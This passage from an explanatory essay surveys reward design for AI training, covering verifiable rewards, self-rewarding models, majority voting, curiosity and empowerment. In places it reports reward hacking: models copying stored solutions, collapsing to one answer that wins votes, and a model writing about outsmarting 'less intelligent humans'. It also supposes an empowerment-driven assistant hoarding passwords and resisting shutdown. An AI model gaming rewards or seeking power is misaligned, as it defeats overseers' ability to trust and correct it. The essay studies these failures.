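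AlphaProof gets a reward of −1 for each step in a proof, so shorter proofs have higher returns. When a proof splits into parts that must all succeed, only the longest part counts. If the parts take 5 and 9 steps, the return from that point is −9 instead of −14.

Silver and Sutton report that AlphaProof started with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by mathematicians and went on to generate a hundred million more. The translations in step 3 were not always faithful, but this did little harm in training, since a mistranslated problem is still a valid problem that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

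At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the contest. Together with a second system for geometry, it scored as high as a silver medallist, though the computation took days and contestants have only hours. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated many variants of each problem and trained on them before trying again. On two benchmarks, this method solved another 15 per cent of the problems compared with a long search alone.

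AlphaProof is relevant here, even though a silver medal is not superhuman performance, because its reward would have been equally reliable for a theorem that no one had proved.

### DeepSeek-R1

Most mathematical writing is in ordinary language, which Lean cannot check. DeepSeek showed in January 2025 that a much simpler verifier could produce large gains. Its R1-Zero model started from a language model trained only to predict text. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek skipped the usual stage of imitating example answers and used only rules as rewards. The rules checked whether the final answer matched the stored one or the code ran correctly, and whether the reasoning followed the required format. The model's accuracy on a selective American mathematics contest rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent.

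This stage used no worked examples of how to reason. The model learned to write longer solutions, and to go back and check them, because these habits led to more correct answers. But its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, because the reward had no term for readability.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek fixed this in the version it released for general use. The company first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then applied the rule-based rewards again with an added reward for keeping to one language. Next it had the model generate many solutions and trained it on the best ones, along with examples of other tasks such as writing. DeepSeek used rewards from a model of human preferences only in the last stage because of the risk of reward hacking.

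### New ability or better odds

R1-Zero may have learned new methods, or it may have learned to use an existing method more often. If verifiable rewards only do the latter, they can't take a system beyond the best it could occasionally do after imitation training.

Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Suppose that before training, a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Its pass@1 is 6 per cent and its pass@256 is almost 100 per cent. If training raises A to 90 per cent and reduces B to zero, pass@1 rises to 45 per cent while pass@256 falls to 50 per cent. Group scoring makes this outcome more likely, because about 85 per cent of groups of eight attempts at B contain no correct answer and so do not reinforce the method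 that solves it.

Much as in this example, trained models did better with one attempt, but untrained ones overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts on every mathematics benchmark in the study. On the Minerva benchmark, with 128 attempts per problem, a model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems before training than after it. In another run, training raised pass@1 from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell. Results on programming and visual problems were similar.

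Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained models' success, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics questions, the untrained model used valid reasoning in at least one solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered correctly, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They also found that the untrained model already gave the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning did widen the range of problems it could solve, but this method requires a stronger model to copy.

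Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) that most such training stops too early. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The training penalized the model for moving away from a reference model, so they periodically reset the reference to let the model keep changing. On some puzzles, the original model failed in every attempt and the trained one often succeeded. The gains were largest where the original had been weakest. On several mathematics benchmarks, however, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts stayed level or fell, as Yue and colleagues would expect.

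The difficulty of the training problems may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what a model had seen. Reinforcement learning increased success over 128 attempts only when the problems were just beyond what the model could already do reliably. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim in its title about training that presents problems in a planned order.

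AlphaProof gives stronger evidence that training can add ability. Late in training, it solved about 30 per cent of historical Olympiad problems with a search of only 300 simulations, a level earlier versions could not reach even with far more search. AlphaProof had an exact verifier and trained for the equivalent of 20 days on 4,000 Google AI chips, so Yue and colleagues' results may apply more to small training runs than to the method in general. They left open whether more training would change the outcome.

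Greater reliability can also amount to a new ability on long problems. If a proof needs ten steps and a model gets each one right 20 per cent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in ten million attempts. Raising each step to 90 per cent raises the chance of a complete proof to 35 per cent. The original model could in principle have found the proof too, but it would have needed an impractical number of attempts.

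### Rewards that work when they are random

A rise in scores after training doesn't always mean the model learned from the reward. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba. Training with correct rewards raised its score on a standard test by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong answer key raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4.

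Random rewards carry no information about mathematics. The researchers traced the gain to the cap on how much one update can change a word's probability. With a cap of 20 per cent, a word with a probability of 0.02 can rise only to 0.024 in one update. The cap never limits increases for a word at 0.85, since 0.85 × 1.2 is more than 1. Without the cap, random increases and decreases would tend to cancel. The cap removes more of the increases for unlikely words, so the model drifts towards what it already does most. Qwen's most common habit was to reason by writing code, which happened to help it with mathematics. Random rewards did much less for models from other families, such as Llama.

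*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, which is that the Qwen model had probably seen the test in its training data. When given the first 60 per cent of a question from the same test, the model could complete the rest word for word more than half the time. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards clearly improved its performance.

These findings weaken many claims from 2025 about what verifiable rewards can teach, because a large share of the experiments used Qwen models and old tests. The problem affects both sides of the dispute over ability, because most of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments also used Qwen models, and a model that has memorised a test may produce the right solution given enough attempts.

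### Mathematics in late 2026

Results on open problems are better evidence because nobody can memorise the solutions. Until 2026, though, the hardest mathematics benchmarks mostly used problems whose answers their authors knew. FrontierMath Tier 4, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a set of research-level problems with answers that a program can check. The best system solved about 5 per cent of them in July 2025. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reported that by September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the test saturated.

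Its successor, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), uses problems that nobody had solved. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website on the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a leading journal. The benchmark gave five AI systems up to $300 of computation per problem and required a complete proof or disproof in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3 per cent.

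Epoch AI's page on *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists solutions to 17 of the 68 problems as of 29 October. The list counts solutions by anyone, but an unreleased OpenAI model produced many of them at once. Epoch links to the Lean proofs, and it set the formal statements in August, before any solution existed.

OpenAI published those solutions on 6 October in a release of 722 manuscripts. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026).

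The rest depend on human readers, who soon found mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke the argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve.

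OpenAI announced three further results on 26 October. It released its model's work on two of them, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast computers can solve certain problems. The third is a claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in a strict mathematical sense. OpenAI has withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examines it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), so outsiders cannot yet count it as a result.

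The Lean-checked solutions to old Erdős problems show that a machine can exceed the best people at some mathematical tasks, since mathematicians had tried these problems and failed. It is unclear how much of that ability came from verifiable rewards, because the model also learned from a vast amount of human mathematics and outsiders cannot inspect its training. Sutherland told Scientific American that claims of a single agent solving problems from one prompt should count as unverified until others can run the model, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

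### A sound check of the wrong statement

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means what mathematicians intended. SiliconANGLE (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI published in August, all with Lean proofs, and added that someone must also judge whether each result matters.

A month later, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean version, but *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a study led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, found that the two do not match. The Lean code proves a weaker version of one estimate and often assumes stronger limits on the derivatives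 of the functions involved, so the Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. Hansen still thinks the Lean code contains a real solution, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem accuse the company of using their data and ideas, which it denies.

Lean still works as a reward when a problem is mistranslated, because a correct proof of whatever statement the kernel receives earns the reward. AlphaProof learned from mistranslated problems without difficulty. Mistranslation becomes a problem when people treat the reward as evidence for a different claim. Checking the translation takes far less effort than checking a proof, since the statement is usually much shorter. Epoch had Bloom review every benchmark statement that a program had translated, and Epoch's checker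 accepts only a proof of that exact statement from standard axioms.

A correct proof can still be a poor piece of mathematics. Scientific American reported experts' complaints that two of the ten August results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit. One mathematician told the magazine that he would have deleted some of the October manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him. A reward that depends only on whether a proof is valid gives a system no incentive to write clearly, credit earlier work or produce interesting mathematics.

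### Tests for software

Specifying what a computer program should do is harder than stating a theorem. Developers normally rely on tests, which run the program on particular inputs and check particular features of the result. These tests can miss errors, and they can also fail a good program by requiring something that was not in the instructions.

SWE-bench Verified shows how often tests can reject correct solutions. The benchmark contains 500 problems from real software projects, each with tests, and people reviewed every problem before its release in 2024. OpenAI abandoned it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, of 138 problems OpenAI's models often failed to solve, at least 59.4 per cent had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or a sixth of the full set. OpenAI also found that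 leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit in the blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 per cent. Some tests required a solution to use the original programmer's exact names for parts of the code, which the task did not reveal. The benchmark could also be too lenient. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied the solution from the project's stored history.

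These are benchmarks, and nobody outside the companies knows whether their private training tasks are better. But developers often build training tasks from the same kind of material. If 2 of 8 answers are correct and a faulty test rejects one of them, the rejected answer scores −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, and training makes it less likely. An answer copied from the project's history would earn the full reward. Errors can also be common in mathematics, even after experts have checked the questions. Epoch's 2026 revision of FrontierMath dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems.

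A verifier is a proxy reward unless the task has a complete formal statement. Its advantage over a human judge is that people can inspect it and fix a fault once for all later answers.

### Work without a checkable answer

Developers have tried to extend the method to work that no program can check, by breaking a judgement into smaller questions. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025), each prompt has its own checklist, and a language model decides which items an answer satisfies. The reward is the weighted share of items satisfied:

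r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of item j and cⱼ is 1 if the answer satisfies it and 0 if not. Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. The checklist gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 2 for asking how long the pain has lasted, 2 for warning against driving and 1 for plain language. An answer that does everything except ask about duration earns 0.8. On a medical benchmark, training with such checklists did around 30 per cent better than training on a single overall mark from a model.

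A checklist is easier to apply consistently than a general impression, but its writer has to know what belongs on it. If a model notices a rare cause of the pain that the writer had not considered, its answer gets no extra reward. Checklists are therefore useful for bringing a model up to expert standards but don't reliably reward it for exceeding them.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) uses a model to grade proofs written in ordinary language. DeepSeek trained this grader, starting from human experts' marks, to find faults in each proof and give it 0, 0.5 or 1. Since the grader could earn reward by inventing faults, another model checked whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then trained a proof-writing model on the grader's marks, and also rewarded it for assessing its own proofs accurately. Using a great deal of computation per problem, the proof-writing model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024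 Putnam competition for university students, in which the best human contestant scored 90.

That is impressive evidence that a learned grader can support work above the level of strong students. But competition problems have known solutions, and experts can agree on whether a proof is complete. In research mathematics, a persuasive argument can easily hide a mistake, as the sign error in OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts shows. A grader that misses the same errors as the prover would reward such an argument.

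### From checkable tasks to research

Developers may not need a verifier for every task if training on checkable ones improves performance elsewhere, but the evidence that it does is mixed. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models and found that most of those that had improved at mathematics had improved little in other fields. In a controlled test using only mathematics problems, a model trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while a model trained to imitate solutions often became worse at them. The study measured other fields mainly with existing benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about work above human level.

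AI research is useful for measuring how far the transfer goes because it combines programming, which tests can check, with decisions that tests cannot check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation for each. The papers' original authors, who knew the questions better than an ordinary reviewer would, then judged the results.

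The agents did all the engineering without human help, including writing the code and running the experiments, but they made little progress on the questions themselves, and the original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few for a reliable estimate of what agents can do, and the authors may have favoured their own approach to the question. Still, the results are what one would expect if verifiable rewards mainly improve work that can be checked automatically, because automatic tests can easily check whether an experiment runs but not whether it was worth running.

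## Rewards the system makes for itself

Several methods turn a system's opinions of its own work, or other by-products of its activity, into a reward. For example, a language model can give an opinion on whether an experiment was worth running, which no test can check. If one of these methods worked for open-ended tasks, developers would not need a separate judge or verifier. But it is unclear where the improvement would come from, because a system that grades its own work starts out knowing no more about the right answer than when it did the work.

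### What a closed system can learn

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, considers an extreme case, a closed system that receives nothing from outside once it has started. An observer measures how well the agent inside performs but cannot pass the result back, so the agent has to learn from a proxy reward within the system. Schaul uses the name Socratic learning for the case in which the agent works in language and its outputs become its later inputs. He gives three conditions for improvement:

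1. Feedback: the proxy must carry enough information to learn from, and it must stay aligned with what the observer wants.
2. Coverage: the agent produces its own training data, which must stay varied enough to include everything the observer cares about.
3. Scale: the agent needs enough computing power and memory.

Schaul expects computing power to keep growing, so he concentrates on feedback and coverage. Neither can replace the other. For example, a critic that always ranks good proofs above bad ones is little help to an agent that keeps writing the same bad proof.

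AlphaGo Zero met all three conditions. The rules of Go determine the winner of every possible game, so the program only had to compute the best moves from those rules, and self-play gave it opponents that improved as it did. Schaul's own example is a system that invents and proves mathematical statements until it proves the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers. A proof checker supplies the reward. He notes that choosing mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback.

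Most subjects have no such rules. Schaul argues that Socratic learning could take performance vastly beyond the initial data, and asks readers to imagine a circle of philosophers who deliberate undisturbed for millennia. They might go a long way in mathematics, and they could also find contradictions in their beliefs and combine facts that nobody had put together. But they could not work out whether a new drug damages the liver unless something they already knew implied it. Schaul's claim is therefore plausible for conclusions that follow from what the system starts with, but much less so for facts that someone would have to observe.

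Schaul says that no current method of training language models gives good enough feedback. Next-word prediction cannot extrapolate beyond its data, human preferences come from outside the system, and an agent can exploit a reward model. He proposes training on many "language games", such as debates and negotiations, each with its own rules and score. A reliable score is easier to write for one narrow game than for everything at once. Something still has to decide which games are worth playing. Schaul hopes this will be easier, because a critic can judge a game after the agent has learned from it, but he concedes that an agent that invents and chooses its own games has no well-defined feedback on the choice. That leaves the problem of specifying a reward for choosing games.

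### A model that marks its own answers

Yuan and colleagues built their self-rewarding models from Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written answers and on 1,630 examples of how to mark an answer out of five. They then ran two rounds of the following procedure:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new prompts.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each prompt.
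3. The same model marked each answer three times, giving points for qualities such as relevance, clarity and expertise, and the researchers averaged the marks.
4. Training made the answer with the highest mark more likely and the one with the lowest mark less likely.

GPT-4 judged the results against answers from GPT-4 Turbo, a stronger model. The self-rewarding model won 9.9 per cent of comparisons before the first round, 15.4 per cent after it and 20.4 per cent after the second. It also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7 per cent of pairs, up from 78.7. This improvement in judging is the most promising part of the result, because an ordinary reward model stays fixed while the language model improves.

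Some of the gain may be superficial. The average answer more than doubled in length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers tend to get higher marks. In their own blind comparisons on 50 prompts, they also judged the later models better, as GPT-4 had. But the models improved little at mathematics and logical reasoning, and their score on a test of factual questions fell from 35.5 to 31.9 over the two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics.

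The system also relied on outside information. The model learned to mark from human rankings, and judgments from another company's model, Claude 2, helped determine when each round of training stopped. The wording of the marking scheme mattered too. A different description of the five-point scale reduced an early version's agreement with human rankings from 65.1 to 26.6 per cent of pairs, presumably in part because equal marks counted as disagreement. Yuan and colleagues expect the gains to level off in practice, but two rounds are too few to show where.

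### Rewarding the most common answer

When a question has a short final answer, a model can vote instead of marking. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, have a model answer each question many times and use the reward

r(y) = 1 if the final answer in y is the most common one in the group, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the right answer to a question appears in 30 per cent of samples, one wrong answer in 45 per cent, and various other answers in the rest. In a large group, the wrong answer wins the vote. Under the group scoring that developers use with verifiers, the mean reward is 0.45 and the standard deviation about 0.50, so each copy of the wrong answer scores about +1.1 and every other answer, including the right one, scores about −0.9. Training makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote by more. With a verifier, the right answer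 would have scored about +1.5 and all the others about −0.7.

With a group of 32 samples, chance sometimes changes the result, but the wrong answer still wins the vote about four times in five. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proof that continued training on this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not it is right. If the two percentages were swapped, the same training would make the model converge on the right answer. For a single question, then, the reward only makes the model's most likely answer more likely, much as a low temperature does for a model trained by imitation.

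### Why wrong votes can still teach something

However, each training step adds up the adjustments from a whole batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found that, in the models they measured, a question's own adjustment accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions. Adjustments from correct votes tended to share a direction, while those from wrong votes pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out.

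In the first batch of one training run, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined adjustment still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of them. They also followed 66 hard test problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong. After 20 training steps, the majority answer was correct on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. So a model that gives a wrong answer 45 per cent of the time and the right one 30 per cent may still move towards the right one if it learns better methods from other questions.

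This works only while the errors are unrelated. When Wilson and colleagues reversed about 20 per cent of correct rewards at random, the expected adjustment to the model kept its direction. They then reversed the same share by penalising the longest correct responses and rewarding the shortest incorrect ones. The cosine between the resulting direction and the right one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a perpendicular one. When they reversed about 31 per cent this way, the model moved slightly in the wrong direction. A misconception that affects many questions would have a similar effect, and a larger batch would not remove that effect.

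Even with unrelated errors, the model improved more from training on true answers than from training on votes. On 500 competition problems, the share with a correct majority rose from 74.7 to 77.2 per cent with votes, and to 84.5 per cent with true answers. These runs were short and used one model from the Qwen family, whose models can improve even when the rewards are random. The measurements of direction cover five models, including two from the Llama family, so they are better evidence than the training gains.

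### When only agreement is left

Longer training on votes can make a model's accuracy collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems and tested it on others. The model's peak accuracy was roughly double its original accuracy whichever collection it trained on. On two of them, training on votes worked about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO, the third and hardest, the model improved just as fast at first. Its accuracy peaked after some 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the final accuracy reached with true answers, and then collapsed.

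The reward jumped as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. Shafayat and colleagues point out that this is an optimal policy, since identical answers always win the vote. Longer training on one of the other collections led to a similar collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a smaller model that correctly worked out that it needed 68.4 grams to make a sugar solution, then gave 0 as its final answer. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. It earned the full reward both times. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines under majority voting in three more Qwen models.

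Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training at the peak, which they could identify using true answers to only 1 per cent of the problems. The second was to collect all the votes from the original model before training, so that the model in training could not change them by agreeing with itself. Training was then stable and worked about as well as with fresh votes, although Wilson and colleagues found that old votes gave a much weaker push in the right direction. The last was to train only on the easiest third of the problems, identified by how strongly the model agreed with itself. Leaving out the harder problems postponed the collapse, but those were the problems on which the model had the most to learn.

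Other methods reward confidence directly. In *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), the reward for answer y to question x is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x)

Under a log-probability reward, a dull answer with a probability of 0.5 earns about −0.7, while a brilliant one with a probability of 0.001 earns about −6.9. This reward favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability, so it is poorly suited to discovering answers nobody would have expected. It can still help where the model's more confident answers are also more likely to be correct. Wilson and colleagues measured a related confidence reward on mathematics problems, after correcting for length. Its cosine similarity with the true-answer direction was at least 0.94 on the Qwen models but below 0.8 on the Llama models.

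### Problems that the model sets itself

People wrote the questions in all these voting experiments. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had a model write its own. The model acts as both a proposer, which sets programming problems, and a solver, which attempts them. Every problem involves a program, an input and the resulting output. The solver may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples.

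The Python interpreter runs each program and rejects any that crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives different outputs on two runs. If the program passes, its output becomes the correct answer, even if the proposer could not have predicted it. The interpreter also checks the solver's attempts. It plays the same role as the rules in Go, because it determines exactly what each of these programs will do, however strange the program is.

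The model can even set problems that it has no hope of solving, such as factoring the product of two large primes, since the interpreter only has to multiply. Such problems teach it nothing, though, so the proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed:

r = 1 − s if s lies between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, the proposer earns 0.75. It earns nothing for a problem that the solver always or never gets right. This reward is a rough substitute for how much the solver would learn. For example, a problem might ask for the output of a program that does a long, pointless calculation and reports whether the result is odd or even. A solver that guesses will be right about half the time, which earns the proposer about 0.5 even if the solver learns nothing.

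This method raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming from 40.2 to 50.4 on coding and mathematics tests. That was 1.8 points above the best earlier model in the comparison, which was trained on 57,000 problems prepared by people. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it trained only on programs. Models trained on human-written programming problems gained an average of 0.65 points in mathematics.

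The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code. Their starting ability made a large difference. The coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. On tests resembling the practice problems, the two larger models kept improving beyond 200 training steps, while the smallest stopped improving. A Llama model gained 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 it gained from human-written mathematics problems.

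Training the proposer to choose problems mattered less than having a reliable check on the answers. When Zhao and colleagues left the proposer untrained, the final score of a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model fell only from 46.8 to 45.4. Variety in the problems mattered more than this training. The proposer normally sees some of its earlier problems and has to write something different, and without those examples the score fell to 43.8.

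Absolute Zero meets Schaul's feedback condition for programs, and its results are good evidence that what a model learns from programming tasks can carry over to mathematics. But the interpreter cannot check whether legal advice is sound or historical claims are true. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing feedback from the web, simulations or the real world, but the system would then no longer be closed. They also found that the reward did not prevent troubling reasoning, as when the Llama model wrote about outsmarting "less intelligent humans" while setting a problem.

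### Curiosity and learning progress

Children explore without anyone scoring them, and researchers have tried to copy this with intrinsic rewards, which a system computes from its own learning or predictions. A curiosity reward is high when the system fails to predict what it sees next. If the system gave the next observation a probability of p, the reward might be the observation's surprise, −log₂ p. An observation it considered certain earns 0, and one it gave a probability of 1/8 earns 3.

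Curiosity can work well as a reward when finding new things also means making progress. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments, most of them games, and many of the agents scored well without being rewarded for it. Game designers usually put new scenes and challenges beyond obstacles, so an agent rewarded for seeing something new has to get past them. When agents played both sides of Pong, however, they learned to keep the ball in play for as long as possible instead of trying to win.

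Unpredictable noise is a worse problem. An agent rewarded for surprise can earn one unit per toss of a fair coin forever, because learning never improves its predictions. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent switch it to a random channel, the agent took much longer to learn its way to the goal. A curious research system could similarly spend its time on a faulty instrument whose readings are always surprising.

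A system can reward itself for learning progress, measured as the fall in its prediction error. If practice cuts the error on a task from 0.5 to 0.4, the reward is 0.1. Coin tosses earn nothing because the error never falls, and a mastered skill earns little because little error remains. But the reward depends on how quickly the system learns, whatever the value of what it learns, so a system could earn it by memorising a telephone directory. The reward may also fall just when an important subject becomes difficult. Schaul regards it as an open question whether such measures could keep a self-improving system both varied and aligned.

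### Empowerment and open-endedness

A different intrinsic reward depends on how much control an agent has over its future. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 under the name empowerment. For an agent in state s that plans n steps ahead, it is

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aₙ ; S′ | s)

where Aₙ is the agent's next n actions, S′ is the state they lead to, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the actions tells one about the resulting state. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is simply the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. An agent in the middle of a grid that can stay still or move in four directions can reach five squares in one step, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. In a corner it can reach only three, which gives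 about 1.6 bits.

Noise doesn't raise empowerment, because the agent doesn't control it. The reward may also encourage useful abilities such as balance, since a robot that has fallen over can do less. But the agent earns reward for having options even if it never uses them. An assistant that accumulated money, passwords and computing power would score well without completing any task, and it would have a reason to stop its owner from switching it off.

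Edward Hughes, Michael Dennis and colleagues define a related property in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They consider a system that produces a series of artefacts, such as designs, proofs or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error on artefact T after studying the first t. The system is open-ended for that observer if its artefacts are both:

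- novel, meaning that for any fixed t, artefacts keep appearing that are harder to predict than earlier ones, so L(t, T′) > L(t, T) for some later T′;
- learnable, meaning that studying more of the series helps, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

AlphaGo could count as open-ended for human players, who found its moves surprising and then learned from them. A broken television is not open-ended, because studying its static doesn't help anyone predict the next screen. Neither is a machine that repeats one proof, because it produces nothing new.

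Hughes and colleagues argue that a superhuman system must be open-ended, but an open-ended system need not be capable. A program that wrote ever more intricate rules for an imaginary card game could meet both conditions in their definition of open-endedness without getting better at anything else. The definition depends on the observer's abilities and on which features of an artefact the observer tries to predict. Anyone who chose those features so that only useful artefacts counted would be specifying a reward.

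These measures are better for getting a system to explore than for judging how well it has done. Burda and colleagues later combined a novelty bonus with the ordinary score in Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare, and their agent beat the average human score. The bonus led the agent to places it would not otherwise have reached, while the game still determined what earned points.

### Reward functions written by a language model

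A developer could also ask a language model to write the reward function. The model was trained on many descriptions of what people want, and it can turn a request into code. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to simulated robots. Suppose the task is to open a door. The share of attempts in which the door opens clearly measures success, but an untrained robot almost never opens it and so has almost nothing to learn from. Useful reward code might also give points for moving the hand towards the handle and for turning the handle.

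RF-Agent finds such code by trial and error:

1. A language model reads a description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. It then writes several reward functions in Python.
2. A separate learning program trains a robot controller on each one.
3. The simulator returns a score F for how well the trained controller does the real task, with a record of how each part of the reward changed during training.
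4. The language model uses these results to write new versions. It may add or remove a term, change the weights, borrow parts from the best functions so far, or deliberately try something different.

A tree search, similar in principle to the one in AlphaGo Zero, selects which versions to develop further, favoring those with high values of F and those it has explored little. Early versions often score close to zero, so the language model also estimates how likely each reward is to produce an expert controller. The search gives this estimate less weight as it goes on. Gao, Zhang and colleagues report that RF-Agent outperformed earlier methods of writing reward code across 17 tasks, including walking and handling objects.

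The system designs its own reward only in a limited sense, because people supply F. The language model turns F, a measure of success that is hard to learn from, into reward code that is easier to learn from, and F determines which version of the code is best. This saves experts a lot of work, and the resulting controller may well outperform one trained on their own reward code. But if a door counts as open under F when the robot has torn it off its hinges, the search will favour reward code that teaches the robot to do that. A language model could also write a reward for good research, perhaps by counting citations or successful replications, but RF-Agent would need an F for good research to select the version that worked.

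## Rewards measured from consequences in the world

A grounded reward is measured from the consequences of an action, not from an opinion given beforehand. In RF-Agent, the simulator records whether a door has opened, so no judge is needed. Many outcomes outside simulators can also be measured, such as a patient's recovery or the strength of a new alloy. A grounded reward can rank results that no person has produced, and it can reward a successful strategy that nobody understands.

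David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton are the best-known advocates of grounded rewards. Their case begins with an older claim that a system's general ability may depend little on which reward its developers choose.

### A simple reward in a rich world

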